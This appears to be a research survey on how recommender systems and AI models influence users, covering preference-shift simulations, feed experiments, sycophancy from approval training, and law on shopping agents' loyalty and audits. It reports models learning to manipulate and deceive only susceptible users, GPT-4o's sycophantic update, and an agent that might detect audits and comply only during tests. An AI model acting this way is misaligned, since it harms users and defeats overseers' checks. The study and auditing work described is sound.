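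Such an experiment would need about 40,000 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point, and about 1.7 million to detect a shift of 0.15 points. Measuring the three parts of the reach calculation separately is therefore more practical. AI companies could report how often users discuss an election or ask what to buy, which would show how many people a persuasive assistant could reach. Researchers could follow people who have had many conversations to find out how much of the effect lasts, since nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated arguments add up or wear off.

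To test the effect on shopping, an assistant's owner could switch off all commercial influence for a random tenth of its users and compare their purchases with everyone else's. The most useful measures would be the prices people paid, how often they returned things, and which product they preferred when they later saw the alternatives side by side. Researchers could also repeat the bookshop experiment with people's own money and make some sponsored products clearly worse or more expensive. If the chatbot still sold those products to half of its customers, it would be costing people money rather than deciding between options they cared little about.

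## Do feeds and feedback-trained assistants change what people want?

Most persuasion experiments test one conversation, but people return to the same feeds and assistants every day for years. This gives the software many small chances to change what they like, and the company that runs it may earn more if users' tastes become easier to satisfy. Researchers have shown in theory and in simulations how this could happen. Studies of real users have mostly measured opinions and feelings, which can shift without any lasting change in what a person wants.

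### Why it can pay to change the user

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. Companies usually train it to increase engagement, which means clicks, likes and time spent. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, model a user whose tastes change along the way. Let *u*(*t*) be her tastes in round *t*, and *x*(*t*) the item she picks from those on offer. Both are lists of numbers, one for each feature an item can have. Her engagement is

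r(t) = u(t) · x(t)

which is high when the item's features match her tastes. Her tastes in the next round, *u*(*t*+1), depend partly on what she has just seen. A system trained to maximise the total, *r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*T*), can therefore raise it by showing her things she likes, or by showing her things that change what she likes.

Suppose a video app recommends videos to a user over ten rounds. She likes a bit of everything, so the app often guesses wrong. Matching her present tastes earns 0.6 a round, or 6.0 in total. The app could instead spend the first three rounds on one narrow kind of video, which she likes less and earns only 0.4 a round. If she gets used to it and becomes easy to predict, the other seven rounds earn 0.9 each. The total is then 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5, which is 25 percent more.

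A system that looks only one step ahead won't start on this plan, because in every round it compares 0.6 with 0.4 and picks 0.6. Even a system that looks further ahead needs enough rounds to make up for the early loss. Both plans total 3.0 over five rounds, and changing the user gives a higher total only from the sixth.

One-step systems can still change people as a side effect. If someone clicks on a few cooking videos and the app shows her more of them, she may come to like cooking more as a result. Companies have also been moving towards training for long-run engagement. Even with one-step systems, a company selects for long-run engagement if it tries several and keeps whichever brings the most people back after three months.

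### What happened to simulated users

Carroll and colleagues trained both kinds of system on simulated users, whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them more profitable. The researchers scored users' choices separately against their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

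| System | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but its users ended up with items that were worthless by their initial tastes. The one-step system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with the long-run system, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

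Nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what simulated users saw and chose. Its estimates were sometimes very inaccurate, but they correctly ranked the long-run systems with and without the penalty. A company might therefore be able to check a new system before releasing it. The simulation can't show how often real systems need such a check, because the researchers deliberately set it up so that a system would do better by changing users' tastes.

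In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles to each user. The system learned by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the early pricing experiments. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each one raised the user's chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

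With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. Then it went back to left-wing articles and got the extra clicks. Getting 12 clicks takes 30 articles when the chance of a click is 40 percent, but only 16 when it is 75 percent. The system exploited every type of user in this way except the centrist.

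That strategy works only if opposing articles polarise people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites some field experiments in which showing people more content from the other side reduced polarisation, and others in which it increased polarisation.

### Experiments on real feeds

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

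People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on the platforms. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that on Facebook they saw 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources and 43 percent fewer uncivil posts. Yet after three months the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A related experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and attitudes again didn't measurably change.

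*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists the researchers' own possible explanations. Three months may have been too short, and people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked by the algorithm. Meta also seems to have changed its usual ranking around election day, during the experiment, so the comparison group may not have seen a typical feed.

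In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied which tweets Twitter's algorithm selects and whether users like them. For each of 806 users, they collected ten tweets from the algorithmic feed and ten from the chronological feed in February 2023, and asked the user about every tweet. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the opposing political party (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling slightly worse about that party.

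Users said they wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement can be a poor guide to what people want to see. But Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to single tweets, and they accept that these reactions may not last.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that moved posts hostile to democracy or to the other party up or down their feeds for a week. Users who saw about 91 percent fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw 23 percent more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, although two degrees is a small change for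 any one person.

People also reported less anger while reading the calmer feed, by about 5 points out of 100, but the survey after the experiment found no such difference. The surveys on warmth took place the day after the experiment ended, so they don't show whether that effect lasted. The extension had no measurable effect on how often people liked or shared posts. A company might therefore be able to remove much of the hostility without losing engagement, and so have little to gain by making people hostile.

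The strongest evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed. Those the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

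Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, more than three times the effect of the assistant that secretly argued with its users for eight weeks. A feed can show political content without the user raising the subject, and about half of the posts in these users' feeds were political.

### Why Facebook users stayed the same and X users didn't

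| Study | Change to the feed | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off for three months | Content and time spent, but not attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off for seven weeks | No political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on for seven weeks | Opinions on current issues, and accounts followed |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down for a week | Warmth towards the other party |

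The two experiments that turned an algorithm off had consistent results. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes which accounts people follow, and those changes remain after it is turned off. Users who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. After the seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm wouldn't have removed those posts, because a chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows. Leaving Facebook altogether does remove them, which could also explain why people's politics have sometimes shifted when researchers paid them to leave.

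But Gauthier and colleagues compared users who had chosen the chronological feed with users who had kept the default, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The two groups may differ in ways that affect how easily a feed sways them. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't change the result, but a trait such as wanting to be in control is harder to adjust for.

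The results also depend on which outcomes the researchers measured. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on party identity or hostility between parties, which probably change more slowly than opinions about recent news. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, perhaps because they targeted it directly. Switching to a chronological feed is much less targeted, and on Facebook it brought in more untrustworthy content while removing uncivil posts. Politics also made up only 13.5 percent of what Facebook users in the study saw.

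None of these experiments demonstrates a lasting preference shift. The Facebook experiments and the Twitter audit show changes in exposure, and the audit also shows momentary reactions. The experiments on X show changes in opinion and feeling. The closest evidence of a lasting shift is that people chose to follow new accounts and kept seeing posts from them. But unfollowing takes effort, so people can keep following accounts that no longer interest them.

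### Training an assistant on approval

A company can also train an assistant on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks. This encourages sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

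Such targeting follows from the reward. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve of sound advice, and the other two approve only if the assistant encourages a bad habit. Giving all 100 sound advice earns 98 thumbs-ups, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can earn 100 by encouraging the habit only in those two users. The behaviour is also easy to miss. A company that checked 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 percent chance of finding none with a susceptible user, and testers who act like ordinary users might never see it. More safety training, or a second model that filters out bad replies, helped in some of Williams and Carroll's settings and backfired in others.

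On 25 April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic by updating GPT-4o, the model behind it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

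Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened its main reward. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in live comparisons responded well to it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that this response persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Longer-term feedback might reveal flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. It could also bring back the problem from the ten-round example, because an assistant trained to keep people satisfied for a year can get more reward by changing what satisfies them. Rewarding an assistant for advice that people still consider good a month later is safer than rewarding it for how often they return, though the assistant can influence those later opinions too.

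The update was available for only a few days, so it provides good evidence of how training can go wrong and almost none about lasting effects on users.

### What flattery does to judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants more certain that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it, so a company that trains its models on user approval would tend to preserve their sycophancy.

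An assistant can mislead people by choosing evidence that agrees with them, even if it says nothing false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. A chatbot told to confirm the user's guess made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers than they should have been. A chatbot with no special instructions had the same effect.

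To see why, suppose the true rule allows 100 sequences of numbers, and a user guesses a narrower rule that allows only ten of them. She assumes the chatbot picks its examples at random from the sequences the true rule allows. Any example that fits her guess would then be ten times as likely if her guess were right, since its chance would be one in ten instead of one in a hundred. If she began with even odds, three such examples should bring her to 1,000 to 1 in favour of her guess. Her reasoning is sound given her assumption, but the chatbot picked the examples because they fitted her guess, so they are not evidence that it is right.

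Both experiments show changes in judgement or belief after brief use, but evidence about longer use is only beginning to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic assistant, and found that this changed how they approached their close relationships. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the same could happen on a much larger scale, because AI companions offer patience that friends can't match.

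This is the closest anyone has come to showing that an assistant changes what people want, because it concerns how satisfying they find other people's company. But a friend may seem tiresome only by contrast with an assistant that always agrees, and that impression could fade once someone stops using the assistant. It would count as a preference shift if people still felt that way some months after stopping.

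### When does influence become manipulation?

People's tastes change all the time, and any recommendation can influence them. A useful definition of manipulation has to distinguish an app that narrows its user's tastes from a music teacher who develops a pupil's.

Carroll and colleagues start from preference changes they trust, called "safe shifts", and measure how far a person has moved away from them. The traveller valued a week at a noisy resort at $1,000, and at $1,500 after a year of an assistant's suggestions, so the gap from her original tastes is $500. If similar travellers who saw random hotels came to value the resort at $1,100, the gap to explain is $400. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. The music teacher would produce a large gap too, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes.

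Kasirzadeh and Evans look at the system's incentives instead. Under their definition, a system exploits "user tampering" when it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect tastes. The video app meets this definition because three rounds at 0.4 make sense only as a way to change the user's tastes. A one-step system doesn't, even if it narrows her tastes just as much by accident. Separating strategy from side effects helps engineers find the cause, but the user may be equally badly off in both cases. The definition also covers the music teacher, who sets dull exercises only because they will change what the pupil can enjoy later.

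Many philosophers judge influence mainly by its method, and call it manipulative if it bypasses someone's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, for instance through deception or pressure. By that standard, the chatbot that picked only agreeable examples was probably manipulative, even though nobody's tastes changed. A feed of honest, relevant posts could change a person a great deal over ten years without being manipulative.

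Another option is to go by what people want to want, as Franklin and colleagues do. Milli and colleagues tried a simple version of this by ranking tweets according to whether users said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed contained less anger. It was also less partisan and hostile, but mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other party and fewer attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks on the other party were about as common as before. People may therefore approve of a feed that makes them more one-sided.

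Whether people approve of a change in their tastes also depends on when someone asks them. The traveller approves of the resort now, but a year ago she would have objected to the change. Asking her in advance would avoid that problem if she could say which new tastes she would welcome, but few people can do that for music they have never heard, for example.

Carroll and colleagues' definition is probably the easiest to apply to real users. A platform could pay a random group of users to accept random recommendations for a few months, then show that group and its ordinary users the same unranked list and compare their choices. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires retraining the system in a simulation where users' tastes never change. Only someone with access to the system and a good model of its users could do that.

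## Can law and design keep an agent loyal to its user?

Courts already have to decide who pays when software buys the wrong thing, and whether a shop may turn the software away. The first question affects loyalty because a company that bears none of the cost of its agent's mistakes has little reason to prevent them. The second matters because even a loyal agent isn't much use if no shop will deal with it.

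### Who pays for a bad purchase

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to spend at most $1,500, and it books a non-refundable room for $1,900. The starting point in US law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody looked at the terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the traveller probably owes the hotel $1,900, as if she had booked the room herself.

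She could try to recover the extra $400 from the company that supplied the agent, but the terms of service usually limit what such companies owe. A signed payment mandate would strengthen her position, because the hotel could have checked her spending limit before accepting.

The Act lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who types 11 nights instead of 1 into a hotel's automated system can cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly and she hasn't used the room. But the Act refers to errors made by an individual, and it isn't clear whether an error by her software counts. Shoppers in the EU and the UK have 14 days after delivery to return most goods they buy online, for any reason, but this right doesn't cover hotel bookings for particular dates.

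The seller's software can make the mistake too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked a flight after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's staff later told him that he couldn't. He asked for the difference, 880 Canadian dollars. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's summary, quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal rejected this defence. It found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to the law firm Dentons.

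A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia doesn't bind other courts, but lawmakers and regulators elsewhere have taken the same position. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI system caused the harm autonomously. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent.

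### When both sides use agents

A buyer who uses an agent might find it harder to make Moffatt's argument. According to Business Law Today, the correct rule was on another page of Air Canada's website, but the tribunal held that customers can't be expected to check one part of a site against another. Software can read both pages in a second, so an airline could argue that the buyer's agent should have noticed the discrepancy.

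Obvious pricing errors raise a similar problem. Courts often let a party out of a contract if the other side knew about the party's mistake, but two programs may agree on a price when no person is watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided such a case in 2020. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold tokens at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court considered what B2C2's programmer had known and expected, found no knowledge of a mistake, and ruled for B2C2.

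That test suits a program that follows fixed rules. When a language model trades, no programmer has chosen the price, and the model may write in its reasoning that an offer looks like a typing error before it accepts. It isn't settled whether a court should treat that note as something the model's owner knew. If courts did, owners would have a reason not to keep such notes.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

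Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop in its user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer then demanded that Perplexity stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Four days later Amazon sued for computer fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

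In its public statement, Amazon argued that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. (Delivery apps used to list many restaurants without asking, and California passed a law in 2020 to stop them.) Amazon also claimed that Comet endangered customers' data and gave them a worse shopping experience.

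Perplexity argued that an agent inherits the permissions of the user who sends it, according to Search Engine Journal. It accused Amazon of denying people the "right to hire labor", as CX Dive reports, and of caring more about showing them advertisements and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Both companies were defending a business as well as a principle, since Amazon earns money from advertising to people who view its pages and Perplexity wants those people to use its browser.

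In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon, finding that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of the accounts while the case continued, but higher courts stayed the order, so it did not take effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

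The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw the order out on 4 August. The federal anti-hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that they also worried Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users. The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, called the court's conclusion right.

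In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Despite that ruling, an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop directly might still break the anti-hacking law. The judges also said that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves users, who have agreed to those terms and whom Amazon might pursue instead of Perplexity.

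Amazon has moved in that direction. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse and showing users a message that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they had accepted.

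Other shops and agents are involved too:

- Amazon updated a file on its site in August 2025 to tell bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to keep out, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.
- eBay's terms have banned "buy-for-me agents" without its permission since February 2026 (PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*). Its own file of blocked bots names Perplexity and Anthropic, among others, as EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* found. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that OpenAI, an eBay partner, is exempt.

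The eBay ban also covers Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, which shops on other companies' websites. In Britain, a dominant platform that blocked rival agents while favouring its own could face a competition case, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*.

### Agents that answer only to their users

An agent with access to every shop may still favour the sellers who pay its owner. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) therefore argue that people should have "agent advocates", which represent only their user, much as a lawyer should represent only their client. They contrast these with "platform agents", which are designed to serve the interests of the company that controls them, an intermediary between buyers and sellers.

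They expect platform agents to win by default because the big platforms already have the users and the data. An advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could merge several social media feeds, or set up a group chat between people on rival messaging apps. It could also read an article, decide whether it was worth the price, and provably forget it if not, so that the publisher lost nothing.

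To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues ask governments to fund computing power and capable open models, since an advocate built on a company's closed model depends on that company's goodwill. They also want common protocols, and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion. They suggest that regulators stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps require them to provide a separate entrance for authorised agents.

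Advocates need that last rule most, because a shop can block them as easily as it blocks Muse. But the same rule would let Muse in, and Meta has far more users to send to shops. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning gives advocates a small advantage if they run on the user's own computer, though those in a private cloud may not get it.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to guarantee an AI system's loyalty, and that a company which sells advocates could later turn them into platform agents. They argue that loyalty is a matter of degree and any increase helps. Running an open model at home would at least stop the supplier from selling each recommendation. The agent could still choose badly. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, agents favoured the top row even though they had no sponsor. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that clearinghouses would become new platforms, because each would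 have only one job. But they model clearinghouses on the existing payment system, where a few card networks have plenty of power despite having only one job.

### A legal duty of loyalty

One proposal is a credential certifying that an agent owes its user a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put the client's interests first and may not take secret payments from the other side. Software can't owe anyone a duty because it isn't a legal person, so the duty would have to fall on the company that supplies it.

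The law professor Jack Balkin proposed something similar in 2016 for companies that hold people's data, calling them "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such a company also owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from conduct that a duty to users would forbid. Meta would face that conflict with Muse. Under a strict duty to users, it would have to give up its fee on sales or get each user's informed consent to the fee.

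A narrower duty could still be useful. A company might charge every seller the same fee and promise that no payment affects which product its agent recommends, but somebody would have to check that it kept the promise.

### How to catch a slight tilt

Suppose payment changes two of every 100 hotel recommendations, and each changed booking leaves the traveller $50 worse off. The average loss is $1 per booking, which nobody would notice, but over 10 million bookings it comes to $10 million.

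An auditor could detect this by swapping the sponsor. She takes two hotels that suit a request about equally well, flips a coin to decide which one pays the agent's owner, keeps everything else the same, and records the choice. After many requests she calculates

D = P(A chosen | A pays) − P(A chosen | B pays)

An agent that ignores payment has a *D* of zero, even if it prefers hotel A for good reasons and picks it 70 percent of the time whichever hotel pays. If the hotels are evenly matched and payment moves two choices in 100 towards the payer, the agent picks A 52 percent of the time when A pays and 48 percent when B pays, so *D* is 4 percentage points. About 2,450 requests under each arrangement would give a four in five chance of detecting that difference. Comparing a paying hotel with no payment would show a gap of only 2 points, so it would take four times as many requests.

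The auditor can also measure the disloyalty in dollars by raising the room rate of the hotel that pays the fee until the agent picks the two hotels equally often. If a $2 increase cancels out a $3 fee, then *w*, the weight the agent gives to its owner's fees, is two thirds.

Salvi and colleagues could randomise sponsorship in their bookshop because they had built it. An outside auditor can't change who pays Meta or OpenAI. She could recruit hotels willing to join and leave a fee scheme on randomly chosen dates, or a regulator could order the company to supply a test copy of its system. A company might detect the test and make its system comply only while it runs, as Volkswagen did with its cars in emissions tests, so the auditor should compare the results with records of real recommendations. The test requests must also come from varied users, because an agent might steer only the most susceptible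 users, as Williams and Carroll's models did.

Regulators have caught a large bias in recommendations before. The hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it helped people find the cheapest rate, but its algorithm gave a lot of weight to how much booking sites paid per click. Evidence in an Australian court case showed that in about two thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest available. In 2022 the court fined Trivago 44.7 million Australian dollars. The harm was easy to prove because the regulator had Trivago's data and experts who could analyse the algorithm, and because the hotel room was the same at every price. It would be much harder to prove that an AI agent had chosen a slightly worse hotel.

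### Rules on influence that are already in force

| Rule | What it requires | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer an option without profiling | February 2024; August 2023 for the first large platforms |
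| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders must disclose payments for a higher place in search results | May 2022 for this rule |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | No misleading actions or omissions that affect consumers' decisions | April 2025 for this part |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No deceptive practices, including disguised advertising | 1938 for this part |

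The AI Act's ban on manipulation sounds closest to the problem, but it would rarely catch an ordinary bias in an agent's choices. A regulator would have to show that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique, that this appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that it caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that lawful advertising isn't in itself manipulation. A hotel that is $50 worse is hardly significant harm to one traveller, though a regulator could argue that the ban also covers harm to groups and add up many travellers' losses. The ban would be even harder to apply to a slow change in tastes, because it requires a distorted decision.

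The Digital Services Act has the better auditing tools. It requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit and lets approved researchers request data from them. But it defines a platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. That definition covers a booking site but may not cover an assistant that writes a private answer to one person.

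Under US law, a company's promises can become enforceable. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after saying they don't, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have a weaker case if OpenAI openly changed its policy first.

The CMA's guidance of March 2026 is the most specific about agents. In one example, a service's agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deal. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The CMA also considers that a company is likely to break the law if its agent steers consumers in ways that harm them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). Breaking consumer law can cost a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The guidance explains existing law and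 adds no duty of loyalty, so a business can still take a commission if it properly discloses the payment.

### Disclosure, duties or competition

Supporters of disclosure want to leave the choice to the user, but the evidence from human readers isn't encouraging. A label and a warning may have made no difference in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who were paid for high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it.

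Disclosure could work better when the reader is software. An agent doesn't skip the small print, and the agents in the mock shop slightly avoided sponsored products. Disclosure would then help protect users from a seller or a booking site, but not from the agent's own supplier. Its supporters still need a field test showing that it leads real shoppers, or their agents, to buy better things.

Supporters of legal duties can cite evidence from finance. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, across US states with different rules, and found that a fiduciary duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. Researchers can calculate the return on an annuity, but there is no agreed way to measure "quiet". Nobody has shown that a court could recognise a breach when an agent's bias is slight, or how many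 free-to-use agents would disappear if their owners couldn't take fees.

Those who expect competition to keep agents loyal can reply that legal duties are slow, but competition depends on users noticing disloyal agents and on rival agents being able to get into the shops. Amazon and eBay are trying to control that access. A regulator could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing the *D* of each leading assistant every year and checking whether users leave the ones with the highest scores.
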